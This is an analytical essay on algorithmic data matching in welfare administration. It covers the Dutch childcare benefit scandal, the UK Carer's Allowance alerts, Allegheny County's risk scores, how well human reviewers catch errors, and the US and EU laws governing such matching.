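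The risk model explains much less of the debt. Toeslagen was already demanding full repayment before 2013, and the tax authority says it never used the model to choose cases for the CAF team, only to add information to some of them. There is some reason for caution about that claim, because in 2017 the tax authority told the regulator that it had no data on second nationalities, which was untrue. Nobody has published how many of the families with large debts first came to a caseworker's attention because of the model.

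Being selected for a check was still dangerous, whether a person or a computer made the selection. A proposal for a 2013 project against bad childminding agencies noted that most agencies and parents had something wrong in their contracts or timesheets. If so, a strict enough check would find a defect in most families' paperwork, and the choice of whom to check largely decided who got a debt. The nationality indicator harmed foreign parents at this stage by making caseworkers more likely to go through their papers.

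The Dutch case differs from ordinary data matching because checking the facts would not have protected Noor. Joan Petrie's flag was false, and a call to the school would have cleared her. A call to Noor's childcare agency would have confirmed that she was €300 behind. The consequence was out of all proportion to that shortfall, but the caseworker could award only the full benefit or none. The Dutch scandal is therefore weak evidence about how often merged records produce false flags, but much better evidence that human reviewers offer little protection when they have to apply a bad rule, as in Robodebt's first year.

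### Why the warnings changed so little

Officials warned ministers. In August 2013, staff at Social Affairs told their minister, Lodewijk Asscher, that full recovery was a very heavy penalty for parents who had believed an agency's offer of free childcare. Late in 2014, tax officials proposed recovering only the unpaid share. Eric Wiebes, who had succeeded Weekers, supported the idea and was willing to raise it with Asscher if their officials could not agree. The officials did not agree, but Wiebes forgot about it and nobody reminded him. Asscher's ministry was busy designing a new childcare funding system, which the government dropped in 2018.

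In March 2017 a senior legal adviser at Toeslagen recommended compensating the parents in CAF 11. The managers did not follow the advice, and Wiebes did not hear of it. That August the National Ombudsman published a critical investigation of the case, covering 232 families. A month later Wiebes told parliament that there was no sign that parents had suffered unnecessary harm. He described this answer to the inquiry as "idiotic".

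The Ombudsman's work had too little effect because ministers took CAF 11 for an isolated mistake. Wiebes's successor, Menno Snel, learned how little evidence there had been against the parents only in June 2019, after questions from journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws. He soon had indications that other group cases were similar, but he let forced debt collection in those cases continue until November, when parliament pressed him to pause it.

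Concealment explains part of the failure, but the division of responsibility did at least as much damage. The finance ministry could say that Social Affairs was responsible for the rules, Social Affairs could say that the tax authority carried them out, and both could point to the courts.

### Compensation and supervision since 2019

By 24 December 2019, 280 of the 287 parents in CAF 11 had received compensation. The government also introduced proportionate awards that month. Its wider scheme, described in the Eerste Kamer's *Toelichting Catshuisregeling Kinderopvangtoeslag* (2021), gives each recognised victim €30,000, or more if their losses were larger. That document went to parliament on 15 January 2021, the day the cabinet resigned over the scandal. The government has since recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims, at a cost of billions of euros.

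A second parliamentary inquiry looked at fraud policy more broadly and presented its findings, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), with the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening* (2024). The committee concluded that a similar scandal could happen again tomorrow. That October, the opposition MP Stultiens reminded the government of this conclusion in *Vragen van het lid Stultiens (GroenLinks-PvdA)* (2024) and asked why prevention was taking so long.

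The tax authority still uses automated tools to select cases. In *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), the regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, urged it to draw up a plan for testing these tools, including against the European rule on decisions made solely by automated means. The regulator also has the tax authority under intensified supervision. In March 2026, it reported on a new assessment of how the tax authority organises its privacy work in *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst* (2026).

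## Do human reviewers catch an algorithm's mistakes?

Checking the facts could not have helped Noor Visser, but it can clear someone like Joan Petrie. A reviewer removes an error only by opening the case, noticing the error and changing the decision. The chance that a wrong decision stands is therefore:

1 − P(reviewed) × P(noticed if reviewed) × P(changed if noticed)

Suppose an agency makes 1,000 wrong decisions and staff review 500 of them. They notice the error in 60% of those cases (300) and change the decision in 80% of the cases where they notice it (240). The other 760 decisions, or 76%, stay wrong.

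The table shows what happens if the agency perfects one part of the process and leaves the rest alone.

| Improvement | Reviewed | Noticed | Changed | Errors that stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60% | 80% | 76% |
| Staff review every case | 100% | 60% | 80% | 52% |
| Staff notice every error they review | 50% | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| Staff change every error they notice | 50% | 60% | 100% | 70% |

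An agency that reviews every case with the same staff halves the time for each one. If hurried reviewers notice only 30% of errors, 76% go uncorrected, the same share as before.

All of these figures are percentages of the incorrect decisions. An agency that reviews a tenth of its cases may still review most of its errors if it picks the doubtful cases.

### Recent evidence on people and AI systems

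Human reviewers can miss an algorithm's mistakes because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output despite evidence against it. They may overlook signs of an error or assume that the system knows better than they do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on AI risks, finds that this bias persists with new AI tools, including in medical diagnosis. The size of the effect seems to depend on the task, the design of the screen and whether the reviewer is held accountable for the result, so no single estimate of how often reviewers notice errors would suit every agency.

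Systems with similar accuracy can also require very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of systems built on large language models, describes a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's cases but only 29.6% of the second's, probably because the second was better at identifying the cases it would get wrong. In an agency with 100,000 cases, that is a difference of 9,600 reviews. An agency that chooses software by its accuracy score alone could easily hire too few reviewers.

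People remain the main check on many such systems. The same paper cites a survey of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields, in which 74% relied primarily on human evaluation. That figure doesn't show how many mistakes those people find.

*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment, gives a more favourable picture of people working with a score. It compared child protection decisions that US workers made with and without an algorithm's risk score. Access to the score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. The researchers suggest that a low score may have led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. The algorithm may therefore have corrected the workers' judgment, a benefit that an agency would miss if it measured only how often people correct the algorithm.

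### The Carer's Allowance alerts that nobody opened

The main weakness in one large British matching programme was that staff did not open the cases. Carer's Allowance pays £83.30 a week, at the 2025–26 rate, to people who spend at least 35 hours a week looking after someone with a disability. Carers can also have a job, but they lose the whole week's benefit if they earn more than a weekly limit, which rose to £196 after tax and expenses in April 2025. A carer who earns a penny too much must repay the full £83.30 (Sayce, 2025, *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments*).

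Since 2018 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has received an alert when tax records show that a carer's pay is above the limit. The alert does not settle the question, because the carer may have expenses that bring her back under it. A caseworker has to check. The National Audit Office's *Carer’s Allowance* (2024) gives the numbers for 2022–23:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Alerts received | about 1,900,000 |
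| Alerts DWP gave priority | about 386,000 |
| Cases available, with alerts about one person grouped together | 107,500 |
| Cases investigated | 50,000 |
| Cases in which staff found or prevented an overpayment | 12,600 |

Staff left 57,400 cases, or 53%, unopened. If those cases were as likely to contain an overpayment as the ones staff opened, they contained about 14,400 more overpayments. The computer deleted a case after 187 days if nobody had opened it.

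Delay is costly under this benefit because the debt grows much faster than the excess earnings. Ruth Hale, an invented carer, looks after her father and earns £2 a week over the limit. The table uses the 2025–26 rate throughout.

| When a caseworker contacts her | Earnings over the limit | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | £8 | £333.20 |
| After 26 weeks | £52 | £2,165.80 |
| After a year | £104 | £4,331.60 |
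| After two years | £208 | £8,663.20 |

With a call in the first month, Ruth could have cut her hours slightly and kept the benefit. Real debts of this size were not rare. In 2023–24, DWP identified 3,386 new overpayments of more than £3,000, from all causes.

Some cases stayed in the queue for years without reaching the top, because each new alert about the same person restarted the 187-day countdown to deletion. Sayce heard of one that had waited more than five years. When a caseworker opened a case, she checked the carer's earnings as far back as 2019, and the bill could cover that whole period.

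A program decided which cases came first, using the type of alert and how often the employer paid the carer, but not how far her pay exceeded the limit. If the program had been good at finding the most promising cases, staff should have found fewer overpayments per case as they worked down the queue, but the figures show no such decline.

| Year | Share of cases investigated | Share of investigations that found or prevented an overpayment |
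|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 9% | 39% |
| 2019–20 | 39% | 38% |
| 2020–21 | 52% | 19% |
| 2021–22 | 48% | 29% |
| 2022–23 | 47% | 25% |
| 2023–24 (nine months) | 52% | 30% |
| 2024–25 | 76% | 29% |

The last row comes from DWP's internal figures, which have not had the checks that official statistics get. The mix of cases may also have changed from year to year. Even so, staff went from investigating half the queue to three-quarters and were about as successful as before. This suggests many of the cases DWP had been leaving to expire were as worth investigating as those it opened.

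Not all of the three-quarters of alerts that were unsuccessful were false. Staff closed some cases because DWP had already acted on the overpayment, and others because the carer had stopped claiming. In some, the carer's expenses did bring her under the limit.

DWP could have investigated more cases. Government auditors found in 2024 that it had set staffing to meet a savings target, which it could reach by investigating about half the cases. Each investigation cost about £43, based on the 2022–23 operating cost of £2.17 million and 50,000 investigations. DWP estimates that it saved £15.71 for every pound it spent on this work in 2023–24, so extra investigations would probably have covered their cost even if they had been a tenth as productive. DWP replied that it would have had to take staff from other work. That is a real constraint, but it doesn't explain why such a profitable team stayed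 so small.

A better explanation may be what the department chose to measure. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, argues that agencies find it easier to measure money saved and violations detected than harm prevented. DWP's business case fits that argument, because it concentrated on savings to the department and gave little weight to how much an early warning would help someone like Ruth.

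The number of people with Carer's Allowance debts rose from 80,169 in 2018–19 to 136,730 in 2023–24, and the total they owed rose from £150 million to £252 million. Not all of this debt came from earnings, and more investigation would itself have uncovered some of it. The government has since paid for DWP to examine every new alert and clear the backlog.

### Reviewers with the wrong instructions

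Caseworkers who opened a case could still reach the wrong result. Many carers' pay varies from week to week, and caseworkers had to decide when to average it. Timms (2026) told Parliament in *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* that the guidance on averaging did not accurately reflect the law between April 2015 and September 2025. DWP expects to re-examine more than 200,000 cases, and it may reduce, cancel or refund the debts of about 25,000 carers. The government has set aside £75 million for the work.

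Some of the overpayments that DWP counted as successful investigations may therefore have been wrong, or too large. A caseworker who carefully follows faulty guidance is very unlikely to notice the errors it causes, however much time she has, and a second caseworker with the same guidance would probably agree with her.

Carers were still waiting for results in October. Milne and Timms's *Carer’s Allowance* (2026), a written question and answer in Parliament that month, covered what DWP was telling them. The minister said DWP already had the information it needed in the vast majority of cases. For some older cases, it may no longer have the records, because data protection rules forbid keeping personal data longer than necessary. DWP plans to open an online form for those carers in late 2026, so the people with the oldest debts may have to request a correction themselves.

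### What workers did with wrong scores in Allegheny County

Caseworkers can notice a wrong output if they have other information to compare it with. The best field evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child protection hotline decide which calls to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which calculates a risk score from merged records on welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health.

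De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe how a call becomes a decision:

1. The tool makes two predictions for each child: whether the authorities will remove the child from home, and whether someone will call the hotline about the child again.
2. It converts the predictions into scores from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score for any child in the case.
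3. The worker also has the caller's account and can look at the family's records.
4. The worker decides whether to investigate. If a child's score for removal from home is 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the call without an investigation.

A technical fault then created a natural experiment. Some database queries returned zero when the true count was higher, so the tool could treat a family with a history of contact with the authorities as if it had none. The researchers later recalculated the scores from corrected data, which let them compare what workers did when the displayed score was right with what they did when it was wrong.

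The workers' decisions changed after the tool was introduced, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Nobody had told them which scores were wrong, so they presumably noticed when a score did not fit the call or the family's history.

This is good evidence that experienced staff can recognise some errors, but it does not show how often they catch wrongful decisions in general. The researchers called a score wrong if it differed from the one the tool should have calculated, regardless of whether the child was in danger. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, which makes them harder to spot and less harmful to miss. A worker who sensibly disregards a wrong score helps one family, but the query that produced the score remains faulty.

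The Allegheny workers' decisions were also less racially unequal than the tool's would have been alone, according to Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. The result held up when the county supplied updated data. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions before and after the tool's arrival and found no significant change in disparities. Both findings can be true, because workers may have prevented the tool from increasing disparities without reducing them below their earlier level. Neither comparison settles whether the workers chose the right families to investigate, since investigation rates can become more equal even when many of the decisions are wrong.

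### Why people follow some outputs and reject others

Research before 2020 found that some people relied too much on automated advice, while others were too quick to reject it after seeing it fail, a reaction researchers call algorithm aversion.

Automation bias can lead a caseworker to act on a false flag or to miss a problem that the system did not flag. A caseworker might confirm Joan's debt even though a letter in the file gives her leaving date, or never look at Ruth's claim because no alert arrived. A clerical slip could prevent an alert, since DWP staff had to switch on earnings alerts by hand when they set up a claim. DWP added a reminder only in October 2024.

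De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the kind of task affects whether people are more likely to trust a system too much or too little. Most studies of automation bias involve questions that somebody could in principle answer, such as what is wrong with a machine or a patient, while most studies of algorithm aversion involve predictions, such as whether a defendant will return to court. Because the future is uncertain, even a good forecast sometimes fails, and people lose faith in it. Caseworkers who check data matches deal with questions of fact, such as whether Joan worked in March. If the distinction holds for government work, they are more likely to trust the system too much than too little.

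Other research in the review found that time pressure and complex tasks made people rely more on automated advice, while holding them accountable for their decisions made them rely on it less. Explanations had mixed effects. They could help users understand how a system worked without helping them judge whether a particular output was right, and some misled people.

People are also more skeptical of some predictions than others. In two experiments, researchers showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. The researchers found no sign of automation bias, because participants did not follow the algorithm more readily than the expert. But in the second experiment, participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher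 belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Researchers call this selective adherence, and it appeared with both the algorithm and the expert.

A later round with Dutch civil servants did not find selective adherence. It took place soon after the childcare benefit scandal, which the researchers thought might have made officials more alert to discrimination. The evidence is therefore mixed, and we can't assume that every caseworker does this. Selective adherence would still be a serious problem where it occurs. An average P(noticed) of 60% could consist of 80% for one group of claimants and 40% for another, and the agency's overall figures would not show the difference.

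### When overrides make decisions worse

Judges' use of risk scores is the clearest warning that more human discretion is not always better. Some US courts give judges a score for the risk that a defendant will commit another offence or fail to return to court. Reformers expected the scores to reduce the number of people in jail. According to the research that De-Arteaga and colleagues reviewed, the scores had either no effect or a much smaller one than reformers had hoped, largely because judges differed so much in how often they followed the recommendations.

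One of those studies found that the gap between Black and white incarceration rates grew after courts introduced the scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often. Judges also overrode low or moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

In Maryland, the mistakes came from people who had miscalculated the recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but went along with mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. Benefit caseworkers could instead be worse at catching mistakes that are too harsh, for example if they expect flagged people to be dishonest.

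The review formula counts only the wrong decisions that staff fix, so it leaves out the errors they introduce. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions, 1,000 of them wrong. With the percentages used earlier, staff correct 240 of those. They also review half of the 9,000 right decisions and sometimes change one by mistake.

| Right decisions changed by mistake | New errors | Old errors corrected | Net effect |
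|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of 4,500 | 45 | 240 | 195 fewer errors |
| 3% of 4,500 | 135 | 240 | 105 fewer errors |
| 6% of 4,500 | 270 | 240 | 30 more errors |

At 6%, the agency would have made fewer mistakes without reviewers. Reviewers are most likely to add more errors than they fix when the system is accurate, because they have more right decisions to spoil and fewer wrong ones to correct. But the net count gives every error the same weight, and some do more harm than others. Wrongly cancelling a valid debt costs the agency some money, while wrongly confirming a false one may leave a family unable to pay its rent. An agency could reasonably accept some extra wrongly cancelled debts.

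### Time, documents and permission to disagree

The problem with Carer's Allowance was that DWP had too few staff for the number of cases, not that staff had too little time for each one. In 2022–23, the equivalent of 64 full-time staff investigated 50,000 cases. That is about 780 each, or three to four a day, with roughly two hours per case. The cases may well have needed that long, because staff had to examine years of earnings and contact the carer. If DWP had responded by setting each person a target of eight cases a day, more cases would have been reviewed, but staff would probably have noticed a smaller share of the mistakes in them.

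The computer slowed the work by assigning each caseworker the next case in the queue and making her finish it before she could have another. Staff could not handle similar cases together. They also had to copy information by hand between systems that could not exchange data, including one from 1997.

Even a reviewer with enough time needs documents. Tax data show what an employer paid Ruth, but not what she spent on expenses that count against her earnings. Carers had to post their payslips because they could not upload them. People who reported a change by post or telephone got no record of what they had told DWP, so they could not later prove they had reported it. In a dispute, the carer has to rely on her memory against the department's file, and a missing payslip can then look like a failure to declare income.

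Sayce found no evidence that the earnings data were wrong, and so rejected comparisons with the Post Office's Horizon accounting software, whose faults led to wrongful prosecutions. But a caseworker could not decide a claim from accurate earnings data alone, because they also needed the expenses and the correct rule for averaging.

A reviewer who notices an error may still leave it alone if disagreeing is more trouble than agreeing. Requiring a manager's approval, as Michigan's consultants recommended, could have had that effect. In Allegheny County, a worker needed approval to dismiss a high-scoring call but not to investigate it, which is sensible because a child may be in danger. Under the same rule in a benefits agency, a caseworker could raise a debt alone but would need permission to clear someone.

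Allegheny's workers overrode wrong scores despite the approval rule, so people can still catch errors under such a rule. That result doesn't show how many more errors they would have corrected without it. The rule's effect probably depends largely on how supervisors react. If supervisors ask for reasons only when staff disagree with the system, a tired caseworker can easily avoid the conversation by agreeing with it.

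### What an override rate can and can't show

Agencies sometimes offer their override rate as evidence about oversight. A rate of 1% could mean that staff approve whatever the computer produces, or that the computer is nearly always right. The three invented agencies below each review 1,000 outputs and override ten.

| Agency | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs changed by mistake | Errors after review |
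|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 300 | 10 | 0 | 290 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 10 | 30 |

If an agency reports that its reviewers overturn 1% of the system's decisions, it could have a good system and excellent reviewers. It could also have a terrible system and reviewers who let almost everything through, or it could be an agency that would do better without its reviewers.

A high rate is no easier to interpret. Staff may be catching many errors, or they may distrust a system that is better than they are. The rate also depends on what the agency records. If a caseworker phones Joan's school, corrects the dates, reruns the calculation and accepts the new output, the figures may not show an override.

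As with appeals, telling these situations apart requires rechecking a random sample of cases, including some in which the reviewer agreed with the computer. The people rechecking them need better evidence than the first reviewer had, such as payslips or an answer from the employer.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Many governments respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, surveys 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some emphasise an official's freedom to override the output, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green thinks the policies share two flaws.

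The evidence mostly contradicts the policies' assumption that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes. People defer to bad advice, reject good advice and are inconsistent about both. Working conditions make the task harder. Hindi observes in *Green* (2025), a short article from the university, that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

Green also objects that the promise of human oversight lets a government go ahead with a faulty or controversial system it might otherwise have hesitated to adopt, because a person will have the final say. When the system causes harm, the agency and the supplier can blame that person for not preventing it. On this view, an oversight rule may be worse than useless because it gives false reassurance. Green wants agencies to show evidence that oversight works before they rely on it.

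The Allegheny findings are the strongest evidence against the claim that people can't oversee algorithms. Workers recognised faulty scores in real cases, under pressure, and their decisions were less racially unequal than the tool's would have been. De-Arteaga and colleagues take this as a warning against full automation. But these workers were well placed to catch errors, because they heard the caller's account themselves and could read the family's records, and because the county intended the score as one consideration among several. A caseworker who sees only a yearly income total and an unanswered letter has much less information for spotting a mistake. Green's claim is too broad if it means that nobody can oversee an algorithm, but it fairly describes many of the jobs that agencies have created.

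Another reply is that removing the reviewer would often be worse, as the higher reversal rate for Michigan's computer-only findings suggests. Green could accept this, because an imperfect reviewer may be better than none and still be a poor reason to adopt a system that produces many errors.

The argument about legitimacy is harder to test, since it depends on what a government would have done if it could not promise a human reviewer. But organisations do seem to use reviewers as a defence. HMRC pointed to its staff when auditors examined the Child Benefit suspensions, and two of the companies behind Michigan's fraud system pointed to the agency's examiners in court.

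## What does the law require before a match is used against someone?

Data-matching laws differ mainly in which step in a case like Joan Petrie's false debt triggers their protections. In the United States, the trigger is the comparison of records, so Joan could have rights even if a caseworker made every decision. In European data protection law, the trigger is usually a decision made by a computer alone, so adding a caseworker can remove the protection. Australia's data-matching statute covers a single programme built around tax file numbers. An agency that knows what triggers a law can often design its matching to avoid that law.

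### The US Act of 1988, step by step

The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 amended the Privacy Act of 1974, the main US law on federal records about people. The 1988 Act does not authorise matching, so agencies need authority from another law, as well as a legal ground for handing over the records. The usual ground is a "routine use", a purpose compatible with the one for which the agency collected the data. The agency must announce the routine use in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. This is a low barrier. Ortiz notes that in 1988 a House committee knew of no match that the Privacy Act's limits on disclosure had prevented.

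The text of the law, in govinfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, sets out the procedure:

1. Decide whether the Act applies. A "matching program" is a computerised comparison of two or more federal systems of records, or of a federal system with state or local records. Its purpose must be to check eligibility for a federal benefit, check compliance with the benefit's rules, or recover money. Comparisons of federal payroll records also count.
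2. Sign an agreement. The agencies that supply and receive the data must state the purpose, the legal authority, each data field, the expected savings, what they know about the data's accuracy and how they will verify the results. The agreement lasts up to 18 months, with one possible extension of a year.
3. Get approval. Each agency has a Data Integrity Board of senior officials, including its inspector general if it has one. The board normally needs an analysis showing that the programme is likely to save more than it costs.
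4. Announce the programme. The agency informs Congress and the White House budget office, and publishes a notice at least 30 days before it starts.
5. Verify the result independently. Before any adverse action, the agency has to investigate and confirm the specific information it is relying on.
6. Notify the person and wait. The notice must state the agency's findings and the right to contest them. The person has 30 days from mailing, unless the benefit programme sets its own period.

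The agency must complete both of the last two steps. If Joan does not answer her letter, the agency still has to verify the match before it can act. Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS instead treated silence as confirmation.

Verification covers the amount of any income, whether the person had access to it, and when they had it. This would have ruled out a debt based only on Leo Marsh's average income, but it might not help Joan. If a caseworker called her school, it would correctly confirm that it paid her $2,400 in March, and the caseworker might then consider the match verified. The call would clear her only if the caseworker also asked which days she worked.

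The definition in the first step also limits the Act's protection to US citizens and permanent residents. The Act probably did not cover MiDAS's basic comparison, because Michigan was comparing what employers and claimants had each told the state, and no federal system of records was involved.

### What the boards approve

The boards could stop a bad programme before it affects anyone, but there is little sign that they do. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Annual Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Report*, its board approved 62 agreements in 2025, 56 of them renewals, and rejected none. Nobody alleged that any agency had broken an agreement. Staff may fix weak proposals before the board sees them, so a year without rejections doesn't prove that it approves everything. But all nine members worked for the department or its inspectors general, and an agency whose proposal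 is rejected can appeal to the budget office.

The cost-benefit analysis is also a weak test of whether a programme treats people fairly. GAO's 1986 method, which Ortiz describes, counts staff, time, facilities, materials and travel as costs, and overpayments avoided or recovered as the main benefits. An agency using it could leave out the harm to a family whose benefit it wrongly stopped. Boards can waive the analysis, and a programme that another statute specifically requires does not need one for its first approval. In one agreement on health insurance subsidies, the agencies acknowledged that their analysis did not show the match was likely to be cost-effective.

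Public notice has a similar weakness, because it works only if people read the Federal Register. An agency must also tell applicants that it may match their information, but a line on an application form does not warn Joan about a particular comparison years later.

### When an agency can skip verification

Congress relaxed the verification rule in 1990. A board can now waive it if the information consists only of a person's identity and the benefit amount the other agency pays, and there is a "high degree of confidence" that the data are accurate. In 1991, the budget office proposed guidance on what that phrase means but never issued a final version.

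The Social Security Administration uses this waiver for Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for poor people who are old or disabled. Under the administration's *Interface Operations and Related Issues* (1997), staff do not need to verify matches with the agencies that pay veterans', railway workers' and federal employees' benefits. If the data need no further work, the system records them, sends a notice and adjusts the benefit automatically.

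This exception is reasonable in most cases. An agency knows what it pays, and its record of a $400 pension needs far less interpretation than a wage total. But the match can go wrong if the program links the pension to the wrong person, and the claimant then has to spot the error from the notice.

### What falls outside the Act

The Act excludes many kinds of matching, including matching for statistics and research that do not affect individual decisions, tax administration, background checks for security clearances, and police searches for evidence against a named person already under investigation. The health department can look for fraud without following the matching rules. Inspectors general (the watchdogs inside agencies) have also been exempt since 2016, and Treasury's annual report leaves out their matches.

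The exclusion for an agency's own records may have the widest effect. An agency can compare its own systems without following the Act, unless it means to take adverse action against federal staff. For example, the Social Security Administration's rules do not require independent verification when its benefits staff use the agency's own earnings file. Merging records could therefore weaken the protection. If one agency lawfully acquires another's data and keeps it in its own system, a later comparison may count as internal, even though the risk to Joan is the same.

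It is unclear whether the law covers a search for one person. The Senate committee that considered the bill wanted it to cover checks on specific individuals, but the final text does not mention them. Ortiz describes a 2014 GAO report that found agencies interpreted the law differently, partly because the budget office's guidance did not settle the question. The budget office said in 2017 that its guidance was sufficient.

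The 1988 Act provides that nothing in its amendments shall "be construed to authorize" a national data bank that combines, merges or links different agencies' records, or the direct linking of agencies' computer systems. An agency therefore can't rely on the Act to build such a database. People sometimes cite the Act as a ban on a national database, but the clause does not stop Congress from authorising one in another statute.

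### What a person can do afterwards

An agency must stop supplying data if it has reason to believe that the recipient is skipping verification or breaking the agreement. A similar duty might have made Australia's tax office ask about Robodebt sooner, although an agency that doesn't ask how its data is used is unlikely to have reason to suspect a problem.

The person affected can ask an agency to correct a record and sue if it refuses. That helps someone whose file lists a stranger's car, but not Joan, because both of her records are correct. She could argue that they were too incomplete to be a fair basis for a decision. To win damages, she would have to prove that the agency acted intentionally or willfully. She would then receive her actual losses or $1,000, whichever is greater, plus her legal costs. If the agency had honestly misunderstood the date on a wage record, she would probably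 get nothing under this law, though she could still appeal the debt.

### The Do Not Pay waiver

In 2025 the government waived the written agreement requirement for many matches through Treasury's Do Not Pay service. A 2019 law already allowed such waivers, and an executive order in March 2025 directed Treasury to use them. White House budget director Vought set out the conditions on 20 August in memorandum M-25-32, *Preventing Improper Payments and Protecting Privacy Through Do Not Pay* (2025). He described the service as poorly managed over the previous four years and wanted agencies to have easier access to it. The waiver runs from 10 September 2025 to 10 September 2029 (Bureau of the Fiscal Service, *Waiver of Computer Matching Agreements for Do Not Pay*, 2025).

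A match qualifies if it meets four conditions:

- Its only purpose is to prevent improper payments by checking eligibility before payment or award, and to recover money in connection with that.
- It uses at least one database in Do Not Pay.
- It involves the records of one federal agency that approves payments, or a state that runs a federally funded programme.
- The payment is of an eligible type. Grants, insurance claims, medical care and refunds qualify, but salaries and travel do not.

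Agencies do not have to apply. They sign a data-sharing agreement with Treasury instead, which is less demanding than the one it replaces.

| Requirement | Under the 1988 Act | Under the waiver |
|---|---|---|
| List of data fields, security and verification procedures | Yes | Yes |
| Estimate of savings in the agreement | Yes | Not among the required terms |
| Assessment of the data's accuracy in the agreement | Yes | Not among the required terms |
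| Expiry of the agreement | 18 months, plus up to a year | No limit set in the memorandum |
| Notice to Congress and the public | Yes | Yes |
| Independent verification before adverse action | Yes | Yes |
| Notice to the person and time to contest | Yes | Yes |

Joan therefore keeps the two protections that matter most in an individual case, but the check on the programme as a whole weakens. The memorandum does not list board approval among its conditions, although it leaves the rest of the Privacy Act in force, including the boards' duty to review matching programmes every year. Since Treasury's board refused nothing in 2025, removing the need for its approval may change little. Losing the expiry date and the accuracy assessment could matter more, because they made officials re-examine whether the data were good enough.

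The same memorandum made it easier for agencies to send records to Treasury. It directed them to identify relevant systems by 19 September 2025 and propose a standard "routine use" for those systems, so they could disclose the records to Do Not Pay. Agencies may send only the data fields directly relevant to preventing or recovering improper payments.

Agencies have begun to rely on the waiver. Modern Action (2026) reproduces an August 2026 notice from the Office of Personnel Management, which plans to compare federal pensioners' records with Do Not Pay. Even under the waiver, the office would still have to show that something other than the match had confirmed a death before it stopped a pension because of a death match.

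### Europe's rule on automated decisions

European law focuses more on the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Stopping a benefit or raising a debt would count as such an effect. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights and interests.

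The last exception matters most for governments, because it lets a parliament authorise automatic benefit decisions, provided the authorising law includes suitable safeguards. Under the other two exceptions, the Regulation itself gives people the right to have a person intervene, to give their own view and to contest the decision.

Agencies can also avoid Article 22 by having an official make the decision. Under European regulators' guidelines, the official must have the authority and competence to change the result, and must consider all the relevant data. A clerk who approves every flag without opening the file would fail this test. The test is harder to apply to a conscientious caseworker who has only Leo's yearly total, since she considers everything she has and may still get the answer wrong.

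In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid the rule by splitting the work between them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a score, and a lender had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the rule would not have protected the woman, because it would not have covered SCHUFA, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

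The same reasoning could apply if one agency sends a fraud score to another that nearly always acts on it. But SCHUFA was about private lending, and a government could argue that its score only selects cases for a real investigation. The Dutch risk model for childcare benefit is a difficult example because its scores led only to checks and delays.

The Court ruled on explanations of automated decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her credit too poor. The Court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles the company had actually used on her data, in a form she could understand. A complex formula would not be enough. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might help. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to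 give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

An explanation such as "If the $2,400 had been for February, you would owe nothing" would tell someone like Joan exactly what to prove. But the specific right to an explanation of the logic applies to the kind of automated decisions Article 22 covers, so an agency may not owe her one if a caseworker really made the decision.

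### The SyRI judgment

A Dutch court stopped a data-linking system without relying on Article 22. SyRI ("System Risk Indication") let public bodies combine records on work, tax, benefits, housing, debts and other matters to find people likely to be committing fraud. The program replaced identities with codes and applied a risk model. Officials then restored the identities behind the high-risk results and examined those results. The system could produce a risk report, which might lead to an investigation. People did not automatically learn that they were the subject of a report.

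Civil society groups sued, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The judges accepted that fighting welfare fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology to do it. But the government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so nobody outside it could check whether SyRI worked as intended or discriminated against the poor neighbourhoods where it had been used. The court therefore found that the law did not strike a fair balance.

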